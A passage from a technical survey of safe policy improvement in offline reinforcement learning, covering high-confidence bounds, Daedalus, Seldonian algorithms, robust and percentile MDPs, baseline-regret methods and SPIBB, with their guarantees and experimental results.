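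A bad choice of $\alpha$ can make the candidate worse, but it can't invalidate the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues require this of a "safe" algorithm, whose guarantee must hold however the user sets its adjustable parameters. The version with the capped bound is safe in this sense, while the t-test and BCa versions are only semi-safe. Thomas and colleagues also call individual policies safe, but this describes the evidence, so the same policy may count as safe given one data set and not given another.

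### Repeating the search as data arrive

A company that deploys a certified policy can use the data it collects from that policy to search for a further improvement. Daedalus, the repeated version of the algorithm, keeps a list of accepted policies that initially contains only $\pi_0$. In each round, it runs the listed policy with the best estimated performance and collects a batch of trajectories. It adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, then searches for a candidate policy and tests it. If the candidate passes and its estimated performance is higher than that of every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and discards the test set.

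In the experiments, $\rho_-$ stays fixed at the initial policy's estimated performance. A later policy can therefore be worse than the one it replaces without violating the guarantee, as long as it is no worse than the initial policy. The user can raise $\rho_-$ after each improvement, but this makes the safety test harder to pass.

If a learner discards its test set, the next test has to start with a single batch. Daedalus2 keeps all the old test data, which tightens the bounds but makes later candidates depend on data used to test them. Suppose a lucky test set causes the algorithm to accept a policy in the first round. That policy generates the trajectories for the second round, and some of them help to choose the second candidate. Daedalus2 then tests the second candidate partly on the lucky data that influenced its selection. The weighted returns are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased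 estimates of that candidate's performance, so the proof fails. With the capped bound, Daedalus2 is strictly safe only until its first change of policy.

Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend Daedalus2. They argue that the old test data have little influence on which candidates come later, and that the capped bound is so conservative that its slack should far exceed the error. They support this judgement about typical problems with simulations but do not prove it.

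Repeating the safety test weakens the guarantee even when the test data are independent. Each round of Daedalus has an error rate of at most $\delta$. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$, which is 10% for $\delta = 0.05$, however many rounds are run. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $\min\{1, k\delta\}$, which is 50% after ten rounds and 100%, and therefore no guarantee, after twenty. The corrected bound adds up the error rates, so the true probability may be lower. If the rounds were independent, it would be at most $1-(1-\delta)^k$, or about 40% after ten rounds. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether this smaller bound holds.

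A user who plans ten rounds and wants a total error rate of 5% can run each test with $\delta = 0.005$. In the capped bound, this raises $\ln(2/\delta)$ from 3.69 to 5.99, which increases the margin for sampling error by 27% and the margin for rare large values by 62%.

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) point out in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that running one policy at a time can also slow improvement. Importance sampling gives precise estimates for policies that resemble the one that generated the data, so those policies are more likely to pass, which favours small changes to the deployed policy. They instead deploy several accepted policies that behave differently and divide the trajectories equally among them, which makes the precision of the estimates more uniform across future candidates. In experiments on three problems, this combined fast improvement with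 safe performance. Cohen and colleagues expect little benefit where all good policies are alike or the accepted policies are already close to optimal.

### How much data the algorithms needed

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on three simulated problems, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\rho_-$ set to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. One was a 4 × 4 grid on which an agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite corner, losing a point for every move. The others were the mountain car problem and an advertising simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data.

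In mountain car, the batch algorithm with the capped bound never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It certified an improvement with 900, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. Versions that used the BCa bootstrap needed as few as 50, and those that used the t-test needed a number in between. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds were tight enough for the algorithm to reach an optimal policy in one step.

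With 200 mountain-car trajectories and either the t-test or BCa, Daedalus2, the repeated version, reached an average return of 0.7 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the batch algorithm reached about 0.6. Each improved policy in Daedalus2 produces trajectories that are more informative about even better policies, whereas the batch algorithm has to evaluate every candidate using trajectories from the initial policy.

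In the advertising simulator, a few thousand episodes were enough even for the capped bound, whereas the evaluation study described earlier needed 2 million trajectories to certify one new advertising policy. The comparison is loose because the data came from different companies, but a learner also has an advantage over an evaluator because it can choose a candidate whose improvement is large compared with its uncertainty, rather than having to bound whatever policy someone proposes.

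Daedalus2 made no errors on the board or in the advertising simulator. In mountain car, its error rate was below 0.6% for every combination of bound and search method, far below the allowed 5%. The advertising result is weak evidence because the performance curves average only ten trials, compared with 100 for each of the other two problems. Even if the true error rate were 5% per trial, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no errors in ten trials.

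The error rates are low partly because the initial policies left much room for improvement. An error requires a candidate whose true performance is below $\rho_-$, so if most candidates are much better, even an unreliable test will rarely make one. The results therefore don't show that the bootstrap version's error rate would stay below 5% when the initial policy is already near the best available. Errors are also measured against an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is 0.02 too low, a policy that is 0.02 worse than the baseline passes as safe, and $\delta$ does not account for this.

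### Constraints other than average return

A test of average return cannot prevent every kind of harm, such as the doubled overdose rate in the hospital example. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the scheme to harms that the user defines. They call their framework Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. An algorithm $a$ turns a data set $D$ into a solution $a(D)$, which may be a policy, a classifier or a formula for making predictions. The designer looks for an algorithm that solves

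$$\max_a f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \ \text{ for each } i,$$

where $f$ measures usefulness and each $g_i$ is a harm that counts as unacceptable when it is above zero. The 2015 algorithm has a single constraint, $g(\pi) = \rho_- - \rho(\pi)$, which is positive when performance falls below the required level.

The procedure is otherwise the same. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate, taking the later test into account, and uses the other part to compute an upper bound on each harm. It returns the candidate only if every bound is at most zero. The option to return No Solution Found is more important here because a user may ask for something impossible. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the framework, gives the example of definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once.

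Each added candidate creates another chance of error, because an error occurs if any bad candidate passes its test. Adding constraints doesn't increase the error rate in this way, because a single candidate must pass every test. A candidate that violates the overdose limit can be returned only if it passes the overdose test, which happens with probability at most $\delta_i$. If every constraint uses $\delta_i = 0.05$, the chance of returning a solution that violates any of them is still at most 5%. However, good candidates fail more often as constraints are added.

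In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. According to UMass Amherst, the gap between the average errors for men and women was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05. Their 95% confidence was not exact because they used normal approximations. The 2019 paper calls such algorithms quasi-Seldonian, equivalent to "semi-safe" in the earlier work.

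Another experiment adjusted the insulin doses of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The comparison method estimated every policy's return by importance sampling and picked the policy with the highest estimate. The reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, yet the method often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common, because maximizing the estimated return selected policies whose estimates were too favourable. The Seldonian algorithm required high confidence that low blood sugar would not increase. It never violated this constraint in 200 trials and found improvements after one to five months of simulated data.

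The framework handles only harms that the user has thought of and can measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models, using the same data split, candidate selection and safety test with a limit on harmful responses as the constraint.

### Testing several candidates

An analyst who tests only one candidate may see it narrowly fail when a more cautious one would have passed. The analyst can instead test a short list, provided that the bounds are strict enough to hold for all the candidates at once. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) does this for language models that draw $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest score. It computes simultaneous lower bounds on the improvement for a fixed list of values of $N$ and selects the value with the highest bound. If no bound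 is above zero, it uses $N = 1$, which leaves the model unchanged. Its guarantee is asymptotic, which means it holds in the limit of large samples.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* builds its short list from policies that differ in how often they depart from the baseline. It concerns a single choice between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. During training, a policy may abstain, and it then receives the average outcome of the two options plus a small bonus $p$. Using half of the training data, the algorithm finds the policy with the highest estimated value and keeps every other policy whose estimate is not clearly lower. It then changes each of these other policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best-scoring one. Finally, it uses the other half of the data to choose among the modified policies, counting the bonus.

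The algorithm uses the bonus only during training. Before the test, it replaces every abstention with the baseline's choice. If two nearly equal policies agree on most patients but disagree on those aged 60 to 65, the resulting candidate treats that group as the baseline does and may change the treatment of everyone else. A larger bonus encourages more abstention, which keeps the candidate closer to the baseline.

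The experiments used five bonuses from 0 to 0.2. The algorithm tests the corresponding candidates from the smallest bonus to the largest and returns the first one that passes. To keep the total error rate at 5%, it allows each test an error rate of 1%. This raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.326 standard errors, so a test needs about twice as much data to get the same margin. Estimating the difference between the candidate and the baseline on the same patients partly offsets this, because the difference is zero and adds no noise wherever both make the same choice.

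*Policy Learning with Abstention* compares this method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one using the capped bound and one using the t-test. It also compares it with Safe EWM, which picks the policy with the highest estimated value and tests it once against the baseline. Each simulated patient had five characteristics, and treatment helped some patients and harmed others. The experiments used data sets of 200 to 5,000 patients and varied the noise in the outcomes and the gap between the baseline and the best policy.

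Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the new method returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of cases. With 1,000 or more patients, it found improvements more often than the alternatives across the range of baseline gaps, and its accepted policies had the largest average gain. With 500 or fewer patients, Safe EWM did better, possibly because the new method divides its training data again and must account for five tests instead of one.

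Its error control depends on a normal approximation, so it would count as semi-safe under the 2015 definition. The simulations also gave every method each patient's exact probability of receiving treatment and kept that probability between 10% and 90%, so no weight could exceed ten. Each patient involved only one decision, so the curse of horizon did not arise.

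## How can a policy be compared with its baseline when the environment itself is uncertain?

The methods described so far reweight whole trajectories, and the data they need can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Model-based methods use the same records to build a model of the environment by estimating the probability of each next state and the average reward after each action. An analyst can then calculate any policy's performance in that model without importance weights. This approach requires the Markov property and, in the methods below, a finite set of states. It must also allow for error in the model, because a policy that does well there may do badly in the real environment.

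### The set of plausible models

Suppose the records suggest that drug B cures 60% of severely ill patients by the next visit and leaves 40% ill. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, keep every model whose transition probabilities $P$ lie within a radius $e(s,a)$ of the estimate $\hat P$:

$$\|P(\cdot|s,a) - \hat P(\cdot|s,a)\|_1 \le e(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

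The left-hand side adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. With a radius of 0.2, the cure rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, because changing the probability of a cure by 0.1 also changes the probability of no cure by 0.1, for a total of 0.2.

Call this set of models $\Xi$. If the records contain $N(s,a)$ independent outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$, then $\Xi$ contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the radius is

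$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states, four actions and 95% confidence, 100 observations of an action give a radius of 0.52, and it takes about 2,700 to reduce it to 0.1. With six or fewer, the radius exceeds 2, the largest distance possible, so the records rule out nothing. In a problem with 1,000 states, a radius of 0.52 takes about 5,200 observations of every action in every state. Petrik and colleagues treat the rewards as known, while Laroche and colleagues allow for an error in them as well.

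### Percentiles and worst cases

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied several criteria for choosing a policy when the model is uncertain. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the formal name for an environment with states, actions and rewards in which the Markov property holds.) In the Bayesian form of their percentile criterion, the analyst starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it with the records to get a posterior distribution $f$. The criterion then selects the policy that can promise the highest performance level $y$ with a given confidence:

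$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{M\sim f}\big(\rho(\pi,M)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 models drawn from the posterior, this roughly means calculating each policy's performance in all 1,000 models, taking the 50th-lowest value as its score, and choosing the policy with the highest score. The probability is over models that could have produced the data, whereas in the definition of Thomas and colleagues it is over data sets. Searching through many policies doesn't invalidate the result, but the result can be wrong if the prior is misleading.

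Since $\rho(\pi,M)$ is an average return, the criterion protects the hospital from being wrong about how patients respond in general, but it does not protect an individual patient from bad luck. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the first parametric uncertainty and the second internal uncertainty.

Optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The survey describes an efficient solution for known transitions and normally distributed uncertainty about the rewards. For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for lists of probabilities, it describes an approximation whose error is of order $1/\sqrt{\delta N}$, where $N$ is the smallest number of times any action was observed in any state. This error bound is useless if even one action has never been tried in some state.

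Robust optimization replaces the percentile with the worst case over a set of models:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M\in\Xi} \rho(\pi,M).$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) derives such a set from the observed history as a confidence region. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that a policy's worst-case value over this set is a lower bound on its true performance whenever the set contains the true model. This holds for every policy at once, because the bound can fail only if the true model lies outside the set. A learner can therefore compare a million policies on the same data without a held-out test, which importance-sampling bounds for individual policies do not allow.

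Robust optimization is tractable if the set is rectangular, as $\Xi$ is. In a rectangular set, an imagined adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The algorithm can then compute the worst-case value of each state from those of its possible successors:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p\in\Xi_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

But this adversary can also choose the worst outcome everywhere at once, which makes the bound conservative, and the shape of the set can make it more conservative still. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one action has three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, with estimated probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. At 80% confidence, a standard set guarantees a return of only 0.025, while the percentile criterion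 gives 0.17. The set needs a large radius because it is uncertain how the probability is split between the two outcomes worth 0.25. That split doesn't affect the return, but the adversary can use the whole radius to make the bad outcome more likely.

Behzadian and colleagues used a set that was narrower in the direction that affects the return. In the same problem, this raised their guarantee from −0.06 to 0.16, although the volume of the set was about the same. Lobo and colleagues avoid building a set at all, and apply the percentile at each state in turn. (The exact percentile in this problem is 0.15, so both 0.16 and 0.17 are slightly too high, probably because of sampling error.)

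### Judging both policies in the same model

A high worst case does not guarantee an improvement on the baseline. Suppose only two models fit the records, and the analyst is considering two replacements for the baseline:

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst case | Worst difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate | 6 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
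| Steady policy | 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Robust optimization picks the steady policy because its worst case is the highest. If model 1 is true, the analyst has replaced a baseline worth 5 with a policy worth 3.

The standard safeguard is to accept a new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case. This test correctly rejects the steady policy, whose worst case of 3 is below the baseline's best case of 5. But it also rejects the candidate, whose worst case is 2, even though the candidate is better than the baseline in both models. Even the baseline fails the test against itself, because its worst case is 1. The test compares one policy's return in model 2 with another's in model 1, but only one of these models can be true.

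Petrik and colleagues instead subtract the baseline's return before taking the worst case:

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{M\in\Xi}\big[\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_b,M)\big].$$

For the candidate, the differences are 6 − 5 = 1 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the joint comparison certifies a gain of 1. This method is called minimizing robust baseline regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the baseline.

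The safety proof takes two steps. The baseline is one of the policies that the search may choose, and its difference from itself is zero in every model, so the maximum is at least zero. If the true model $M^*$ is in $\Xi$, the true difference cannot be smaller than the worst difference over $\Xi$. Therefore

$$\rho(\pi_S,M^*)-\rho(\pi_b,M^*) \;\ge\; \min_{M\in\Xi}\big[\rho(\pi_S,M)-\rho(\pi_b,M)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

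Since $\Xi$ contains $M^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is no worse than the baseline with at least that probability. If no policy guarantees a gain, the baseline is a solution, so the algorithm doesn't need a No Solution Found output.

The joint comparison helps most when the policies differ only in states where the data are good. In an example from the 2016 paper, the baseline makes a mistake in a state with known transitions and acts optimally in a state with very uncertain ones. The optimal policy corrects only the mistake. Its return could be as low as −9 and the baseline's as high as 10, so the standard test rejects it. But the uncertain state affects both policies equally, and the optimal policy gains exactly 1 in every model. If a new policy acts differently in an uncertain state, the uncertainty no longer cancels and the guaranteed gain shrinks.

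Laroche and colleagues write the same comparison as a percentile criterion. They maximize average performance over the posterior, while requiring a posterior probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the new policy is at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline when both are evaluated in the same model.

### The difficulty of solving the joint problem

In a known environment, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but the joint problem may require a randomized policy. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. One alternative action earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each beats the baseline in only one model, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with a coin flip earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which guarantees an average gain of 0.5 in either model.

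Petrik and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard. Even for a fixed candidate, finding the model in which it does worst relative to the baseline is NP-hard. In ordinary robust optimization, the adversary can pick the worst transitions for each state separately. It can't do so in the joint problem, because the same transitions affect both policies, and a change that hurts the candidate may also hurt the baseline. The difficulty disappears if the analyst knows the transitions for all the baseline's actions exactly, because the baseline then has the same return in every model and the problem reduces to ordinary robust optimization.

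The same paper bounds how far an exact solution can fall short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, then

$$\rho(\pi^*,M^*)-\rho(\pi_S,M^*) \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e_{\pi^*}+\bar e_{\pi_b}\big),$$

where $\bar e_\pi$ is the average radius over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the true environment. The shortfall also can't exceed the baseline's own, provided that $\Xi$ contains the true model. A policy that is optimal in the estimated model has a similar bound, with the largest radius anywhere in place of the two averages. The joint method's bound is therefore better when the rarely observed actions are ones that neither $\pi^*$ nor the baseline takes. If all the radii are equal, it is twice as large.

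The bound is numerically weak. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front is 180, while returns can only range from −10 to 10. In the problem with ten states and four actions, limiting the shortfall to 1 would take about 3.5 million observations of each action that the two policies use.

Because the exact problem is hard to solve, Petrik and colleagues tested an approximate algorithm. It sets the radius of the uncertainty set to zero for every action that the baseline takes, then solves the remaining robust problem. They argue that the baseline's transitions are usually well estimated, since the baseline often generated the data, and that errors in transitions often affect both policies similarly. But the smaller uncertainty set may exclude the true model, in which case the safety proof no longer applies.

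Laroche and colleagues raise three objections to the algorithm. If the baseline gives every action some probability, the algorithm sets every radius to zero and optimizes the estimated model without allowing for error in it. The algorithm also takes so much computation that its failure rate is hard to measure except on simple tasks. Finally, it needs a conservative safety test to regain a guarantee, and that test consistently failed in their experiments.

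The 2016 experiments were more favourable. One used a grid of 36 states representing customers' progress through a website and their satisfaction, with a baseline that ignored satisfaction. The approximate algorithm improved on this baseline even with few samples, when the other methods did much worse. Optimizing the estimated model could give a policy significantly worse than the baseline. The approximate algorithm also did best in most cases in the other experiment, which involved buying and selling energy with a battery. The battery's physics were known, so only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain.

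These results are averages over 40 runs for the grid and five for the battery, so they don't show how often a run fell below the baseline. A uniformly random policy collected the grid data, so the algorithm did well there even without extra data on the baseline's actions.

### Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward

Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, had already proposed a method that needs only an ordinary optimizer. It keeps the estimated transitions and lowers the reward of each action in proportion to its error radius:

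$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a).$$

The estimated model with these lower rewards is the reward-adjusted MDP.

The adjusted model never overstates a policy's performance if the true model is in $\Xi$. Fix a policy, and let $v(s)$ be its return from state $s$ in the true environment and $\tilde v(s)$ its return in the adjusted model. Each return is one step's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

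$$v-\tilde v = \big[\,r-\tilde r+\gamma(P^*-\hat P)v\,\big]+\gamma\hat P(v-\tilde v),$$

where $P^*$ and $\hat P$ are the true and estimated transitions under the policy. No value can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so an error of $e$ in the probabilities changes the expected value of the next state by at most $eR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. After discounting, this is exactly the amount that the adjustment subtracts from the reward, so the term in square brackets is never negative. Now let $m$ be the smallest value of $v-\tilde v$ in any state. The equation gives $m\ge\gamma m$, and since $\gamma<1$, $m$ cannot be negative. The adjusted return is therefore a lower bound on the true return from every state.

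The same argument works for any other model in $\Xi$, so the adjusted return is never above the robust worst case either. The adjusted return takes less computation than the worst case but is usually more conservative. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the penalty is nine times the radius. In the ten-state example, the penalty for each use of an action is 0.9 if the action has 2,700 observations and 4.7 if it has 100, although no reward is larger than 1. The penalty is this large because it allows for the possibility that an estimation error could replace the best possible future with the worst, which Chow and colleagues note is rarely realistic.

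Maximizing a lower bound can still select an unsafe policy, like the steady one in the table. Chow and colleagues therefore adopt the new policy only if its adjusted return exceeds the baseline's performance, which they assume is known from long use. In the 2016 version, the adjusted return must exceed the baseline's best case over $\Xi$.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) points out that this penalty depends only on how often an action appears in the records. A rare action therefore gets the full penalty even if all its possible next states are equally good. An older method by Schneegass and colleagues instead carries the estimated variances through the calculation of a policy's value.

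Users may also choose the penalty's weight by trial. Laroche and colleagues chose it by grid search, and reported the resulting policies' performance even though the safety test failed every time. A weight smaller than the derivation requires still steers the policy towards well-recorded actions, but the adjusted return may be higher than the true return.

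## What is gained by copying the baseline wherever data are scarce?

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, searches only among policies that act exactly as the baseline does wherever data are scarce, so it needs no penalty on uncertain actions. Copying the baseline requires the analyst to know its action probabilities, but not its performance.

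### Counting visits and copying the baseline

SPIBB first counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. State-action pairs that appear fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, where the user chooses $N_\wedge$, form the bootstrapped set, and the new policy keeps the baseline's probabilities for them. In each state, the algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

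Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and their estimated values are 1, 2 and 0. The third action is rare in the data, so it keeps its 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to the second action, so the new probabilities are (0, 0.8, 0.2).

Laroche and colleagues also propose a relaxed version, which can lower a rare action's probability but not raise it. In the example, it gives (0, 1, 0). If the third action's estimate were 5 instead of 0, both versions would give (0, 0.8, 0.2), because neither lets a rare action gain probability.

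The relaxed version has no safety proof. Suppose the first two estimates are correct, but the estimate for the third action comes from a single unlucky trial:

| Policy | Probabilities | Average value if the third action is worth 0 | Average value if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Strict SPIBB | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Relaxed SPIBB | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

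The strict version gains 0.5 over the baseline in both cases. It takes the third action exactly as often as the baseline does, so the value of that action cancels when the two are compared. The relaxed version gains more if the estimate is right, but it does worse than the baseline if the third action is really worth 10.

The algorithm calculates the value of the current policy in the estimated model, applies this update in every state, and repeats both steps until the probabilities stop changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that the strict version finds the best policy in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on the bootstrapped set. This takes about as long as ordinary optimization, whereas the exact joint comparison of Petrik and colleagues is NP-hard. But SPIBB misses any improvement that depends on using a rare action more often.

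### The safety theorem

Let $\pi$ be the policy that the strict version returns and $\hat M$ the estimated model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $\pi$ is at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline in the true environment, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big].$$

The first term allows for error in the model. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which errors can accumulate. The square root is the error radius of a state-action pair visited exactly $N_\wedge$ times, so it shrinks as this threshold rises.

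The second term, in square brackets, is the gain the model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies searched. If the predicted gain exceeds the error term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

The policy still takes rare actions whose outcomes the model estimates badly, so the proof has to show that this does no harm. It groups each well-observed action with any rare actions the baseline takes before the next well-observed one. Suppose a hospital's protocol gives drug A and occasionally follows it with an unusual drug C. The records may contain little data on C, but they contain many examples of giving A and then following the protocol, and the proof needs only the average outcome of that combination.

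The estimated return of any allowed policy is therefore off by at most $2\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the square root above. The estimate may be too high by this amount for the new policy and too low by the same amount for the baseline, which gives the factor of 4. The argument requires that the baseline generated the data, because otherwise the records wouldn't show what happens when someone gives A and then follows the baseline.

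### Millions of visits in theory, 5 to 20 in practice

The main test environment in the SPIBB paper has 25 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so $V_{\max}=1$. From a theorem of Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues derive a count that would be sufficient without any copying. If every pair has at least

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

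visits, the policy that is optimal in the estimated model is at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline with probability $1-\delta$. For $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the fraction is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so every pair needs about 8.2 million visits. With 100 pairs, the data set would have at least 820 million steps.

With SPIBB, the pairs below the threshold no longer need this much data, but the theorem has a larger constant. If the predicted gain is zero, the threshold must be about 32.8 million for the same $\zeta$. A predicted gain of 0.1 lowers it to 8.2 million. The baseline earns 0.4 in this environment and the best policy earns 0.6, so the largest possible gain is 0.2, and even predicting that gain leaves the threshold at 3.6 million. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that a factor of 2 in their proof is unnecessary. Removing it would divide all three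 thresholds by four.

The experiments mostly used thresholds of 5 to 20. With $N_\wedge=20$, the error term in $\zeta$ is 128. The performance of any two policies can differ by at most 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the policies these experiments produced.

Copying the baseline for rare state-action pairs removes those pairs from the error term. In the earlier bound of Petrik and colleagues, a single unobserved action could make the guarantee empty, and this would have happened in all the SPIBB experiments. With SPIBB, the user can set the threshold for copying high enough to get a meaningful guarantee. With realistic amounts of data, however, every pair may fall below that threshold, and the algorithm then returns the baseline.

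Later bounds are tighter but don't close the gap. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) give the best bound they know of. It comes from earlier work and uses the quantiles of a beta distribution. In the same environment, with no predicted gain, it lowers the sufficient threshold from 32.8 million to about 13 million. With $N_\wedge=20$, the error term falls from 128 to about 63, still far above 1.

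The newer bound helps more in problems with more states. Under the original formula, the required count grows in proportion to the number of states because of the factor $2^{|S|}$, while under the new bound it grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 states, the required count falls from about 900 million to about 22 million. Engelen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose $N_\wedge$ by hand because existing methods need so many samples.

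### Tests in small environments

The evidence for small thresholds is therefore experimental. In the first test, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10%, and backwards 5%. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, and used every method to train a policy on each one. They report the mean performance of these policies and the mean over the worst 1% of runs. The second measure is demanding, since a method could do badly in 4% of runs and still satisfy a 95% guarantee.

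Plain batch reinforcement learning, which optimizes the estimated model without safeguards, improved on the baseline on average but fell well short of the optimum. Its worst runs were disastrous, sometimes even with very large data sets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that they appear only once or twice in thousands of trajectories. If the agent happened to slip sideways towards the goal the only time it tried such an action, the model predicts that the action always has this effect, and the optimizer plans a route that relies on it.

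More data didn't always help. The implementation gave actions with no data the lowest possible value, so the policy avoided them, but if an action had been tried once, it used that single result as the action's value. A larger data set can therefore lead the policy to rely on an action it would otherwise avoid, based on only one trial.

The reward-adjusted MDP penalized an action with $N$ observations by $\kappa/\sqrt{N}$. In theory, $\kappa$ should be about 100 here, but 0.003 worked best. At 0.002 or below, the method behaved like plain batch learning, and at 0.004 or above, its policies avoided the goal, where data were scarce. At 0.003, its mean performance was as good as that of relaxed SPIBB, but its worst runs on small data sets fell below the baseline.

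Robust optimization did worse than plain batch learning. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where there were enough data to be confident that nothing happens. With its safety test switched on, it returned the baseline for every data set with fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

High Confidence Policy Improvement came close to being safe, but its best compromise between safety and performance was at $\delta=0.9$, a confidence level of 10%. In a large sample, a t-test bound at this level lies about 1.28 standard errors above the estimate, so it favours uncertain candidates. The comparison also used a modified version of the 2015 algorithm. Instead of testing a single candidate, the modified version computed bounds for 11 mixtures of a trained policy with the baseline and returned the mixture with the highest bound.

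Relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The strict version did slightly worse, and fell below the baseline only with low thresholds and ten trajectories. With $N_\wedge=20$, both were more cautious on small data sets but came close to the optimum on large ones. This tolerance of different thresholds matters in practice because an analyst with only a fixed set of records can't find the best settings by running policies in the true environment, as the experimenters could.

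The relaxed version probably did better because a reasonable baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so rare actions are usually poor and worth dropping. A second experiment supports this explanation. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, an action's rarity was no longer related to its quality, and the strict version did slightly better than the relaxed one. Both versions still clearly outperformed the other methods, although the proof doesn't cover data collected by a policy other than the baseline. They were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories.

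The benefit of copying also depends on how good the baseline is. Laroche and colleagues generated random environments and set the baseline's performance at between 10% and 90% of the way from a random policy to the optimal one. With the weakest baselines, almost any change is an improvement, so plain batch learning and the reward-adjusted MDP had the best mean performance and safety, while SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. With the strongest baselines, relaxed SPIBB had the highest mean, and only the two SPIBB versions were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues count a policy as safe if it loses no more than half the baseline's remaining distance to the optimum, which for the strongest baselines is about 5% of the distance from random to optimal.

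### When no state occurs twice

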